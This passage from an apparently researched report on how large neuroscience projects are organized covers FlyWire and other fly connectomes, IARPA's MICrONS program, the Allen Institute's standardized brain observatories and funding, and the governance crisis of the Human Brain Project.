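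More than 200 people made over 100 edits each, and contributors came from more than 50 laboratories. Counts of FlyWire's wider membership vary by source. The Association of American Universities' *Mapping an Entire (Fly) Brain* gives more than 146 laboratories at 122 institutions, while a report of a webinar with Murthy and Seung gives 127 institutions. These membership figures probably include people who joined but edited little or nothing, so the first two counts are a better guide to who did the work.

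Paid proofreaders did most of the proofreading for FlyWire, rather than volunteers or scientists. In the early years, laboratories corrected the reconstructions of neurons they wanted to study, which covered only part of the brain. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the rest, with staff from two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and ariadne.ai in Switzerland. They started with every central-brain fragment that contained a cell nucleus, moved on to other fragments in order of synapse count, and stopped at a fixed threshold. The second half of FlyWire was therefore much like Janelia's operation, with trained staff working through a list.

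To measure errors, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with others the team had flagged as doubtful, without knowing which were which. The original reconstructions scored 99.2 percent on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrongly included volume. The connections are much less complete than the neurons' shapes. FlyWire identified the neurons on both sides of only about 42 percent of the detected synapses, because attaching the thinnest twigs would have taken an unreasonable amount of work.

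Some errors came with the borrowed data. Three members noticed that the cells around a naturally lopsided structure were on the wrong side, and the team eventually confirmed that Bock's images were mirrored. The team corrected the labels but could not flip the images. Twenty people in one building might also have caught the mirroring, but it helped to have specialists in obscure brain regions looking at the data.

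### MICrONS and its funder

Much of FlyWire's software grew out of tools that the Allen Institute and Princeton had built to proofread MICrONS's map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported both MICrONS and the Seung laboratory. Its managers had clear goals that went beyond producing a map.

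Jacob Vogelstein, IARPA's program manager, announced MICrONS in January 2015. In *New funding opportunity*, he describes the goal as improving machine learning with algorithms that copy how the cortex represents and learns things. Teams had five years, divided into three phases, each ending with a test of their algorithms. The algorithms had to judge which images were similar in phase one, sort images into classes in phase two, and recognize changed versions of an object in phase three.

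IARPA split the work into experiments and theory, slicing and imaging, and reconstruction and data storage. Applicants could bid for any combination of these, but each had to submit a management plan and explain how its work would affect the other areas. The groups had to coordinate because the anatomists had to image the same brain whose activity the physiologists had recorded.

IARPA funded three teams at once, with a total budget of $100 million (Scientific American, *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*). The Harvard team received $28 million (Harvard Gazette, *28m challenge figure out why brains are so good at learning*, 2016). The second team was split between Carnegie Mellon University, which received $12 million, as Spice reported for the university, and Harvard's Wyss Institute, which received $21 million. The Wyss group planned to label cells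 with RNA barcodes, according to GeekWire. The third team was Baylor, the Allen Institute and Princeton, and the Allen Institute's contract was worth $18.7 million.

Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, judged the results as an outside evaluator. *Sandia to evaluate if computational neuroscientists are on track* describes its planned tests. Sandia staff designed artificial objects, checked that people sorted them as expected, then gave each algorithm one example and tested whether it could find the other members of the class among thousands of images. Another Sandia group compared the teams' brain models with what neuroscientists already knew. FlyEM, whose steering committee included many of the people doing the work, had no comparable outside evaluation.

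The MICrONS laboratories worked in sequence. Baylor researchers recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons over 14 sessions while a mouse watched film clips, then shipped the animal to the Allen Institute, which imaged its brain and sent the images to Princeton. In 2016 Christof Koch, the Allen Institute's president, said that the work had "virtually no margin for error". This arrangement lets each laboratory do what it does best, but a failure at one stage holds up all the later ones. In FlyWire, when a laboratory lost interest, the project lost only that laboratory's work on its own neurons.

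IARPA's summary of the program, *MICrONS*, reports a proof of concept in mid-2019, when a brain-informed algorithm beat the state of the art, and final algorithms that handled noisy images better. These are modest results for a program that aimed toward human-like proficiency. The map has been much more successful. The team released it in 2021 and published ten papers in *Nature* and related journals in April 2025. Among them, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, linked the recorded activity to the wiring, and others described cell types and a model that predicts how neurons respond to new videos. When the papers came out, the former program manager who had coordinated the work praised the map, in a statement from the Allen Institute, as the first platform for relating structure to function at the scale needed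 to understand intelligence. The praise is fair, but IARPA's tests were designed to measure a different achievement.

The five years were also too short to finish the proofreading. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, took over part of the cost. NIH RePORTER's *Structure and Function of a Cubic Millimeter of Cortex* (2020) records a $6.35 million grant to Princeton, running to August 2024, for a crowdsourced system to proofread the mouse data. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* reports that the agency was still paying for proofreading in 2025.

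### A brain and nerve cord in one fly

The FlyWire method spread quickly. In 2021, members of a community working on a female fly's nerve cord wrote their own rules for proofreading and data ownership. *Automated reconstruction proofreading and data ownership guidelines* (Phelps and Mark, 2021) describes the editing interface as very similar to FlyWire's. Jasper Phelps was later a lead author on the paper from a larger project, which groups at Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere published in *Nature* in June 2026.

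For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), Bates, Phelps and colleagues cut the connected brain and nerve cord of one female fly into 7,010 slices. They followed FlyWire's approach to proofreading and opened the data to collaborators in July 2023. Over about three and a half years, 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years on the data.

The team also saved experts a great deal of labeling time by using shape and connections to match neurons to earlier maps, instead of naming most of them from scratch. This linked 147,846 neurons to a known cell type.

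### How the consortia compare with Janelia

Three large fly maps now have published figures for proofreading labor. Two of the maps come from consortia, and the third, of the male fly, comes from a collaboration that Janelia led.

| | FlyWire brain | Female brain and nerve cord | Male brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Consortium | Consortium | Project team with partners |
| Published | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 (released 2025) |
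| Proofreading, person-years | 33.1 | 38.6 | 44 |
| Neurons | 139,255 | 155,916 | 166,691 |
| Minutes per neuron | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| Synapses with both neurons known | about 42% | 18% | 40% |

The three groups needed almost the same labor per neuron. All three had much better software than the hemibrain team, which needed about four hours per neuron, and this seems to have mattered far more than the choice between a consortium and a project team. The comparison is imprecise because each group decided for itself when a neuron was finished, and the 2026 consortium counted some that it had proofread only roughly. Its map is also much less complete than the other two, with fewer than half as many of its synapses connected at both ends.

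Dorkenwald and colleagues found FlyWire about as accurate as the hemibrain, although its images were coarser in depth and its segmentation method was older and needed less computation. They argue that better alignment software has removed the accuracy advantage that once justified Janelia's slower and more expensive microscopes. This is a serious challenge to FlyEM's choice of FIB-SEM, but the method may have other advantages. Janelia's software detected 312 million synapses in the male fly, against about 130 million in FlyWire's brain. Some of the difference comes from the nerve cord, which the male fly's count includes, and the finer images probably account for some of the rest.

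FlyWire's five years from launch to a whole brain can't be compared directly with FlyEM's longer timeline, because FlyWire started with existing images and so skipped years of work. FlyWire's list of contributions credits Janelia laboratories with the images, their first alignment and the synapse predictions, and Google with the main viewer. The cell-type labels for the central brain started from the hemibrain's. The 33 person-years don't include any of this work.

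FlyWire also benefited from the attention that the hemibrain had won. When the Princeton group was recruiting in 2020, fly researchers could already look up connections in a third of a brain and knew what they were missing in the rest. Janelia had spent more than a decade persuading skeptics. Persuading scientists to help with FlyWire was also difficult, but the hemibrain gave its leaders a much better argument than Janelia had started with.

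The total cost of each of these projects is unknown. FlyWire received funding from American and British public funders, the Wellcome Trust, IARPA, Princeton, Google and Amazon, and no single budget covers it, so outsiders cannot work out what the map cost. Having several funders made the project less dependent on any one of them.

Consortia have a clearer advantage in giving contributors credit. FlyWire recorded every edit, so contributors could show what they had done, whereas Janelia's technicians became authors because their employer chose to include them. The same record prevented much repeated work within the community, since one laboratory's corrections to a neuron applied for all the others.

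### Was it wasteful to map the fly more than once?

Proofreaders have spent more than 160 person-years on four large maps of the same species, including the hemibrain. The two most recent cover nearly the same tissue, and different groups made them at the same time. Someone who wanted a mouse connectome sooner could fairly question this duplication.

The best argument for mapping a second fly brain is a comparison of the first two maps. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports 4,179 cell types in FlyWire's brain, of which 3,166 could be robustly defined by comparison with Janelia's hemibrain. Connections that had more than ten synapses, or supplied more than one percent of the receiving cell's input, were very likely to appear again, but the exact number of synapses varied a surprising amount, even between the two sides of one brain. The most common cell type in the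 mushroom body was almost twice as numerous in FlyWire's fly as in Janelia's. With only the hemibrain, nobody could have known whether such a number was typical of fruit flies or particular to one fly.

The maps are not fully independent checks on each other. FlyWire's annotators began with the hemibrain's cell types, and the 2026 group took most of its labels from earlier maps, so a mistaken label could be copied from one map to the next. Agreement about the wiring is better evidence than agreement about the labels, because the flies, the images and the segmentation software were all different.

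The second map was therefore worth its 33 person-years of work, and it also added the parts of the brain that the hemibrain had left out. The main reason to have two brain-and-cord maps in 2026 is to learn which circuits differ between the sexes, since one fly is female and the other male. Checking one map against the other is a lesser reason.

Some of the duplicated software was harder to justify. Princeton and Janelia each had their own segmentation method, proofreading system and website for searching the results, so other programmers had to write tools to move between them. Bates and colleagues avoided much of this duplication by reusing FlyWire's system. They also revised the categories in FlyWire's map and in Janelia's earlier nerve cord map so that researchers could compare all three maps.

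## How did the Allen Institute industrialize neuroscience?

A single organization can prevent duplicated work by collecting the data once, to a fixed standard, and giving it to everyone. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, which sliced and imaged the mouse brain tissue for MICrONS, has worked this way since Paul Allen founded it in 2003.

### From atlases to a ten-year plan

In Borthwick's *Unlocking the Brain With Open Data*, a 2016 roundtable discussion for the Kavli Foundation, Christof Koch, then the institute's president, said that Allen wanted to do something that universities could not. The institute's first product was an atlas of the activity of about 20,000 genes in the mouse brain. It released the data three times a year to its own scientists and everybody else. It took the idea for these releases partly from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographs the sky and lets any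 astronomer use the images.

In *How can the Allen Institute Help to Prepare the Next Generation?* (2014), Jane Roskams, one of the institute's executives, counts 30 public data releases in its first ten years, all on time. She described the institute as "industrial scale, milestone driven", and the description fits its more than 5,000 engineered mice, over a million microscope slides and 50,000 website visitors a month. The atlas makers had an easier job than FlyEM, because they mostly had to repeat a known procedure thousands of times.

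An atlas shows where things are, and Allen wanted more. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, writes that he asked the institute to help solve a problem in neuroscience, and that it chose vision. Koch and Clay Reid presented the new plan in *Nature* in 2012, in an article called *Observatories of the mind*. The plan was to run for ten years, and Allen put up $300 million for the first four. Fairhall, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, quotes the aims that Koch set that year:

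- classify the types of cell in the mouse's visual cortex and work out how they connect
- observe the cells' activity in behaving mice
- build models that derive this activity from the structure
- understand how it all relates to visual perception

The institute also planned to study the human cortex, using tissue from operations and from people who had died (Koch, 2014, *Exploring cortex in a high-throughput manner by building brain observatories*).

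By 2016 the Allen Institute had 310 staff and a budget of $75 million, or about $240,000 per employee. Koch (2016) gives these figures in the slides *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex*, and describes the institute's culture as between that of a university and a biotech startup. A corporate board oversaw the institute, and a scientific advisory board and project councils advised on the research. The budget ran for ten years, with a 20 percent match from outside funders.

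### One mouse on the production line

The Allen Brain Observatory is the clearest example of the method. It records the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the mouse's visual system, under the same conditions every time. Koch claims in his slides that nobody had tried to do this routinely and at high throughput in behaving animals. The Allen Institute's *Allen Brain Observatory* (2018), a 26-page technical paper, describes the procedure in detail, including the brand of glue.

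The mice come from engineered lines in which selected neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active. Surgeons operate when a mouse is 37 to 63 days old, and only if it weighs enough (at least 16.7 grams for a female). They replace a 5-millimeter disc of skull with glass and cement a frame to the head. The frame fits an identical clamp on every instrument, so the head always sits at the same angle. Technicians then show the mouse a moving bar and film the blood flow in its cortex to locate each visual area.

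Each mouse spends eleven days getting used to the equipment. On the first two days, a technician handles it for a minute or two and lets it explore. By the last day, it spends an hour with its head clamped under the microscope, free to run on a wheel. The recording takes three one-hour sessions on different days, and the operator finds the same neurons each time by matching the pattern of blood vessels. The mouse watches gratings, photographs and film clips, including one from *Touch of Evil*. Software prompts the operator through each manual step and sends the files to a central store. After the recordings, the staff kill the mouse and image its whole brain so they can place every recording in a shared three-dimensional atlas, averaged from 1,675 brains.

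Most stages have numerical limits, and a recording that breaks one doesn't go into the dataset. A few of them:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Map of the visual areas | Software must find at least six areas, with no more than three corrections by hand |
| Position of the eye | The center of the mouse's view must fall within 15 degrees of the expected point |
| Brightness | No more than 1,000 saturated pixels, and no loss of more than 20 percent during a session |
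| Stability | The tissue may drift no more than 10 micrometers in depth |

Fixed limits leave less to the judgment of the person who collected the data, who may be hoping for a particular result. They also require more animals. Koch's slides list 53 surgeries and 25 mice for the first release, so probably fewer than half of the mice that had surgery met them.

The institute publicly released the data that passed. The first recordings came out in July 2016, and the institute's main journal paper about them did not appear until 2020. The finished survey covered over 63,000 neurons in six visual areas and 14 lines of mice, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023). A second survey followed in October 2019. It used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that pick up electrical signals directly, to record more than 40,000 units,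 each probably a single neuron.

Laboratories that use the same standard animals can share the same fault. When the institute reviewed its early recordings, it found abnormal bursts of activity, like those that occur between epileptic seizures, in some mice that made the glowing protein across much of the brain. It added a five-minute test before imaging, screened every later recording for the bursts, and marked the affected data it had already released. Outsiders had downloaded some of these data, and *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* (2018) had to drop 17 of the 216 mice for this reason. Every user of those mouse lines shared the problem, but a small laboratory with a handful of animals might never have noticed it.

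### Questions, ownership and careers

Koch describes the usual ethos in neuroscience, in which one graduate student builds the instrument, trains the animals, collects the data, writes the analysis program and publishes. The student and the professor pick a question that a grant committee will fund. They usually keep the data to themselves until the paper is out, because the student's next job depends on the paper.

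Allen and the Allen Institute's leaders chose to study vision for ten years. The staff who ran the Observatory collected data without a specific hypothesis, and anyone could analyze the recordings, free of charge and for any purpose, before the institute's own scientists had published.

Careers also worked differently at the institute. De Vries and colleagues say that the surveys depended on hardware and software engineers, research associates and project managers as well as scientists, and few university laboratories can offer such people lasting jobs. In a 2022 proposal for larger observatories, Koch and other researchers say that careful record-keeping is hard in a university laboratory because students and postdoctoral researchers leave as their careers advance. In 2014 Roskams listed a new framework of positions with its own career plan, under the rule that the team's success was the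 institute's success. Ed Lein, who joined in 2004 as the institute's first neuroscientist, now runs one of its largest programs. *Shanahan Fellowship at Allen Institute / UW* (Shea-Brown, 2025) advertises three-year posts for newcomers to neuroscience, starting at $106,780 a year, well above what American universities usually pay researchers at that stage.

The staff gave up some freedom in exchange. The Allen Institute held its first internal competition for research ideas in 2025, 22 years after it opened, and employees sent in 40 proposals. That suggests a fair amount of unmet demand for a way to propose research.

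### The argument for team science

Koch and Allan Jones, the institute's chief executive, defended this way of working in the journal *Neuron* in November 2016. As GeekWire reported, they argued that a professor working with only a student and a postdoctoral fellow would never make sense of something as complicated as the brain. They pointed to physics, where teams of thousands had found the Higgs boson and detected gravitational waves.

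They advised teams to agree jointly on specific goals, build trust through "open and transparent decision-making", share responsibility and credit as widely as possible, and maintain morale with plenty of formal and informal communication. They also wanted every paper to include its full analysis code, and data to go into curated public repositories, to help reduce the number of biomedical results that other laboratories fail to reproduce.

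Most of the management advice is sensible, but it comes from the two people at the top, who offer it as lessons from experience. Junior staff's views of the decision-making would be better evidence. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, and Koch gave some of the reasons himself that year. Astronomers have one sky and telescopes that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so they have to cooperate. A neuroscientist's instrument costs half a million or a million dollars, and there are many species, ages and brain regions to choose from. Fairhall adds that no single experiment in neuroscience could confirm or refute an overarching theory, whereas one can in particle physics.

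The advice about credit is the hardest to follow, because an institute can share credit internally but has little control over how the rest of the field gives it. De Vries and colleagues regret not attaching permanent identifiers to their data releases, which would have made reuse easier to trace. Their best example of untraced reuse is a Janelia dataset for calibrating fluorescent signals. It has five citations on Google Scholar, but they think more than 100 papers have probably used it.

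### Does a standard dataset narrow the questions?

Fairhall thinks large projects tend to collect data because it is safe. They can report progress in neurons or cubic millimeters, which is much easier than reporting questions answered. They have to fix most experimental settings early to keep the data comparable, which makes it hard to follow up an interesting result or adopt a better tool. She also worries about groupthink. In the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* (2016), she had already argued that small teams may be better at working out a new idea. That article also describes a plan by Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget for medium-sized collaborations that would organize themselves. *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"* (2026) objects that reliance on large funders gives nonscientific considerations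 more weight in the choice of aims.

The Observatory adjusted its procedure as it went. It moved the screen after checking where the mice were looking, and it dropped a second mapping session because the first map held up for four weeks. It also released its Neuropixels survey only two years after the probes' developers published them. These changes improved the experiment but did not alter it much. In both surveys the mice sat and watched, so nobody can use those recordings to learn how the same neurons behave when a mouse has to make a decision. The institute later ran separate surveys of mice performing a task.

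But outside researchers found far more in the data than its designers had planned for. By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues had counted 104 papers and preprints that reused the two surveys, with first authors at 50 institutions. Some of the best papers had little to do with vision. The Neuropixels probes passed through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to reach the visual parts of the brain, and at least three groups published on the signals from there. One found hippocampal neurons that responded to particular moments in a film but stopped when the researchers shuffled the frames. Another group, studying vision, found that seeing a grating once weakened the cortex's response to it for up to 22 seconds, even with other images in between.

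Many other users wanted raw data for testing software. One group ran six programs that sort electrical signals into separate neurons on a single recording. Over 1,000 units were each found by only one program, and just 73 were found by five or more. Simulations suggested that most of the disputed units were false. The institute had used one of the six programs in its own pipeline, so publishing its raw data let outsiders check that step.

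For comparison, de Vries and colleagues cite CRCNS, an older archive that one laboratory started in 2008. It holds 150 datasets, of which only 28 appear to have been reused, and lists 111 papers that used them. The two Allen surveys were used in nearly as many papers, 104. But the archive's list must be far too short, since many users of the Janelia calibration data got it from CRCNS. The archive also cost much less to build.

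The data took work to use. Soon after the first release, Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University (not the Jacob Vogelstein who ran MICrONS) said that the institute had put out about 30 terabytes, but that the tools for analyzing them were still "in a fledgling state". De Vries and colleagues later interviewed eight scientists who had published with the data. The scientists complained of slow downloads, processing steps that were hard to follow, and a change of file format that broke older software. Several asked for different visual stimuli. All eight had succeeded, so the interviews don't cover anyone who gave up. The institute stopped building elaborate web pages for browsing the results because most users preferred to download the files.

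Overall, standardization limited the experiments more than it limited the questions.

### Experiments on request

The institute announced OpenScope in 2018 to address the remaining problem. Once a year, outside scientists propose experiments, a panel of experts picks the best, and the Observatory's staff run them on the standard pipeline and hand over the data. Koch, Svoboda and colleagues (2022), in *Next-generation brain observatories*, say that the review is blinded. The program especially suits theorists, many of whom have no laboratory to test their ideas in.

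OpenScope is a small program. NIH's *OpenScope* (2021), the public grant record, lists $1.5 million for 2021, about 2 percent of the institute's 2016 budget. In *Allen Institute launches neuroscience initiatives on perception, recognition, and psychedelics*, Tidwell describes a round of four projects, including one on how neurons react to magic mushrooms. Fairhall calls OpenScope a limited version of what she would like to see, because proposals had to fit existing training and recording procedures. The NIH grant was due to end in March 2026, but the Allen Institute's *Neural Dynamics* page still listed the program in April.

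Koch and colleagues want to go much further, with central observatories for mice and monkeys that would also accept proposals for entirely new tasks. They acknowledge that a facility that accepts any species and any behavior loses economies of scale, while one that is too standardized interests few researchers. Fairhall, Mainen and Pouget, who had argued for smaller or more bottom-up science in 2016, co-wrote the paper six years later, so they were willing to back a central facility as long as outsiders could choose the experiments.

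### How far the plan got

The ten-year plan did well on its first two aims. By 2021, according to Fairhall, it had produced the most complete classification yet of cell types in the cortex and the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex), the public recordings, and hundreds of papers from inside the institute. MICrONS addressed the connections between cells. But Fairhall wrote that an understanding of how cells, connections and activity produce perception was "still elusive".

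Koch would probably have agreed. In 2016 he said that neuroscience had not yet reached the point of Galileo or Kepler, and in 2022, the plan's last year, he and his co-authors wrote that single, precisely defined goals were hard to find in the field. The plan had such a goal, but the institute had no agreed way to measure progress toward it. The institute could count cell types and recorded neurons, so it delivered those.

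### After Paul Allen

Allen died in 2018, a little over halfway through the plan. He had directed that the proceeds of his estate go to philanthropy, and his sister, Jody Allen, took charge of the estate. Rui Costa, a neuroscientist from Columbia University who had sat on one of the institute's advisory councils, succeeded Jones as chief executive in 2022. GeekWire's *The neural dynamics of teamwork* reported that the institute expected to grow from about 600 to 700 employees that year, partly with money from the Paul G. Allen Trust. These figures include staff outside brain research, so they can't be compared directly with the 2016 figure of 310. By December 2026, the Allen Institute's *Meet the SIPE team* page listed seven divisions, or "science accelerators", including immunology, synthetic biology and a new one that uses AI to design biological systems.

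The institute made its largest change of direction in June 2026, when it formed the Brain Health Accelerator out of its brain science division. The accelerator aims to develop gene therapies for diseases such as Alzheimer's and ALS, with a first clinical trial within five years. According to GeekWire's *Allen Institute's big new bet*, this is the first time the institute has made treating disease its goal. Lein, who leads the accelerator, said, "We've been descriptive in our nature for our whole existence". The maps are still useful to him because they show which genetic switches are active in each type of cell, and a therapy could use those switches to act only on the cells a disease attacks.

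The accelerator has $400 million over 14 years, or about $29 million a year, compared with the $75 million a year Allen's funding came to in the first four years of the ten-year plan. Lein's group has nearly 60 people and expects to reach 200, who would cost about $48 million a year at the institute's 2016 spending per employee. The accelerator will therefore need more money, and Lein expects new partners to join.

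### Depending on one patron

Allen could quickly commit $100 million to a gene atlas because no grant committee had to agree that it was worth the money. He could also wait for results, and his ten-year plan was twice as long as IARPA's program for MICrONS. In Koch's recollection, nobody in neuroscience publicly released their data at the time, but Allen's scientists could publish data before papers because their funding didn't depend on the next paper. By 2016 Allen had given the institute $500 million.

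It also meant the institute's direction depended on what interested one person, and then on the people who took over from him. Allen wanted an atlas, then an explanation of vision. The institute has since moved toward disease and AI. Lein says Allen had always hoped the work would eventually help patients, so his successors may be doing what he would have done.

Much of the estate's science money now comes through the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation with a $3.1 billion endowment that launched publicly in August 2025. Jody Allen, who chaired the institute's board when it hired Costa, chairs the fund's board, and Jones is a member. The institute therefore still has a few friends among the people who decide how the money is spent. In May 2026, GeekWire reported that the fund's first chief executive had left after nine months, with no reason given.

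The institute has somewhat reduced its reliance on Allen's money. His fund is providing half of the money for the Brain Health Accelerator, and the rest comes from others, including $100 million from Jeff Bezos's family. Outside money is not entirely safe either, because the NIH has budget troubles of its own. Lein said the institute could manage without the NIH but could not do as much.

The Allen Institute for AI, a separate organization that Allen founded in 2014, has had a harder time with the same funder. In 2026 the fund shifted its support toward applied uses of AI and began asking the AI institute to submit proposals for funding. According to GeekWire, this contributed to the departure of several leading researchers, including chief executive Ali Farhadi, who went to Microsoft with at least nine colleagues. GeekWire also reported that all programs planned for 2026 were fully funded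 when he left, so the immediate problem was not a shortage of money.

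## What went wrong with the governance of the Human Brain Project?

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Human Brain Project, had to win a public competition for funding, whereas Paul Allen could start a brain institute without anyone's agreement. Markram won with a promise that most of his colleagues doubted. He and two other scientists then controlled the project's budget, and within six months they had expelled a group of neuroscientists whose goodwill they needed.

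### The flagship competition

In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, announced plans for "flagships", ten-year research projects with budgets of about €1 billion each. The EU would pay half, and national governments, universities and companies would pay the rest. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* that politicians wanted the flagships partly to help European industry catch up.

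The Commission chose the Human Brain Project through a competition described in *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017). It called for proposals in July 2010, received 21 eligible proposals, and chose six in January 2011. Each of the six groups then got about €1.5 million and a year to refine its plans and find supporters. They submitted full proposals in October 2012, and a panel of 25 experts judged them. On January 28, 2013, the Commission announced two winners, the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene.

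The Commission kept the names of the 25 experts secret, even after the decision. According to Scientific American, at least one was a neuroscientist and the rest came from other fields. The Commission argued that naming them could have "repercussions on the personal and professional life of the experts". That is a fair reason for secrecy while a jury is deliberating, but continued secrecy after the decision kept neuroscientists from learning how closely the jury had examined a plan that many of them thought impossible.

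Markram was a professor at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and had made his name by recording from two connected neurons at once. Since 2005 he had run the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a small piece of a rat's cortex on an IBM supercomputer. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, put that piece at about 100,000 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, or 860,000 times as many. In a 2009 talk, Markram promised to simulate all of them: "We can do it within 10 years." He suggested that the simulation would help researchers find drugs, replace some animal experiments, and perhaps be conscious. When he won the competition, he had not published a comprehensive account of Blue Brain's results in a peer-reviewed journal.

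Ebell said such promises grow when someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting version and soon everyone, including the scientists, is repeating it. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubts that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". He said so in a 2023 *Nature* article, which Scientific American republished as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

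Some of the founders think critics have paid too much attention to the simulation. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, estimates that detailed simulation of the human brain made up perhaps 10 percent of the planned budget and effort. Far more was meant for brain-like computer chips, databases, atlases and simpler models. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, adds that most participants thought from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years. Both accounts are plausible, and together they make the project look worse, because the press, the public and probably the jury heard mainly about a goal that took up a tenth of the plan and that most participants did not expect to reach.

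The plan also changed after the competition. According to Frégnac, the contract that Markram and EPFL negotiated with the Commission gave more weight to databases and supercomputers, and less to neuroscience, than the winning proposal had.

### The cut and the open letter

The project started in October 2013 with 112 institutions and a first phase of two and a half years. EPFL coordinated the project. The executive committee had three members: Markram, Richard Frackowiak, who was also a professor at EPFL, and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given one university and three researchers nearly all the power to design and manage the project, when experienced agencies such as the European Space Agency usually run projects of this size.

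The committee soon had to plan a larger second phase. In March 2014 Destexhe hosted a meeting of the project's board in Paris, where it voted on whether to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and thought. Destexhe recalls that nearly half of the project opposed the cut and that the three directors forced it through. Stanislas Dehaene, who led the cognitive program, resigned along with its other principal investigators, 18 people in all. The new plan also dropped research on monkeys and limited most experiments to human brain imaging and atlases. Markram has said that the dispute was about how to divide the money. Destexhe wrote seven years later that the reasons were still unclear to him.

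Germany's Bernstein centers and the Gatsby unit in London, both leaders in theoretical neuroscience, had already withdrawn just before the project began, after a conflict with Markram over the research plan. The project therefore tried to unify European neuroscience without some of the people best placed to say what a simulation should test.

On July 7, 2014, neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget, who later advocated medium-sized collaborations, coordinated it. The signatories wrote that the project was "not on course", criticized its governance, and asked for a transparent review. If the review could not fix the problems, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on individual researchers' grants instead. The message had more than 150 signatories at first and eventually more than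 800. They included Rui Costa, who later became the Allen Institute's chief executive, and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October.

The signatories also promised not to apply for "partnering projects", which was the more serious threat because these projects were meant to supply about half of the budget. Researchers would raise money from their own governments, and the Human Brain Project's managers would then decide whether to admit them. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could also leave the planned databases empty. Markram's committee depended on outside neuroscientists for this money and much of the project's data, but had given them little say in its plans.

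The project's defenders compared it to earlier successes. Frackowiak called it "a CERN for the brain", after the European particle physics laboratory, and others pointed out that biologists had at first criticized the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists at CERN share large instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses, and that the genome project had a well-defined goal. The fly connectome also had a clear endpoint, but Markram's simulation did not, since nobody had formulated the hypotheses it was supposed to test.

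### What the mediators found

The project's board of directors agreed to mediation in the fall of 2014. Wolfgang Marquardt of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center, chaired the mediation committee, which had 27 members from inside and outside the project. One member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter. According to Scientific American, all but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee's 53-page report came out in March 2015.

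The mediators found serious conflicts of interest in the project's governance:

- Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which divided the money among the 112 institutions.
- Markram and several other board members received money for their own projects through the board's decisions.
- Markram belonged to all the advisory boards, so he was reporting to committees that he sat on.
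- He also supervised the administrative procedures and chose members of the management team, as the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

Some overlap of this kind is common, and FlyEM's steering committee had it too. But that committee did not have to divide a budget among more than a hundred competing institutions, and its members all answered to the institute that paid for the project. In the Human Brain Project, a laboratory that lost its place could appeal internally only to bodies that included the people who had removed it.

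Frégnac thinks EPFL may also have had a conflict of interest because it was already managing Blue Brain, although he concedes that no institution with similar experience had volunteered. He also complains that the central administration filled 52 well-paid positions before the scientific work was well under way. Its planned share of the budget was 7 to 8 percent, as much as the project intended to spend on theoretical neuroscience. Carrozza and colleagues give a lower figure for the project's management spending in the flagships' opening phase, 4.7 percent, but the graphene project spent only 1.5 percent.

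The Commission could have caught most of this in 2013. According to Scientific American, it did not insist on the usual checks when it set up the project, and it began to mention governance problems only after the open letter. Its own review, by another panel whose members it did not name publicly, came out days before the mediators' report. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, in The Scientist, reported that the reviewers echoed some of the critics' concerns and wanted new governance. But in a September 2015 presentation to their national funders, the project's managers listed the review as positive and said it had ranked the project as good (Human Brain Project, 2015).

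On February 26, 2015, less than eight months after the open letter, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). In March it adopted the mediators' recommendations and planned separate bodies for governance, evaluation, science and budgets, as Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015) reported. A 22-member governing board replaced the committee. Mainen thought the mediators had done their work well, but he said in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that he did not yet know what practical effect the changes would have.

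Markram lost his place in the leadership. During 2015 he stopped attending the project's internal meetings and sent a representative instead. That year the project's managers also ordered him not to speak to the press. He later said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". Destexhe, who supported the reforms, still thinks the project would never have won the competition without him.

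### Six recommendations

The mediators also made six recommendations about the science. The project's record on them is mixed, although *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists them and concludes that the project "responded in full".

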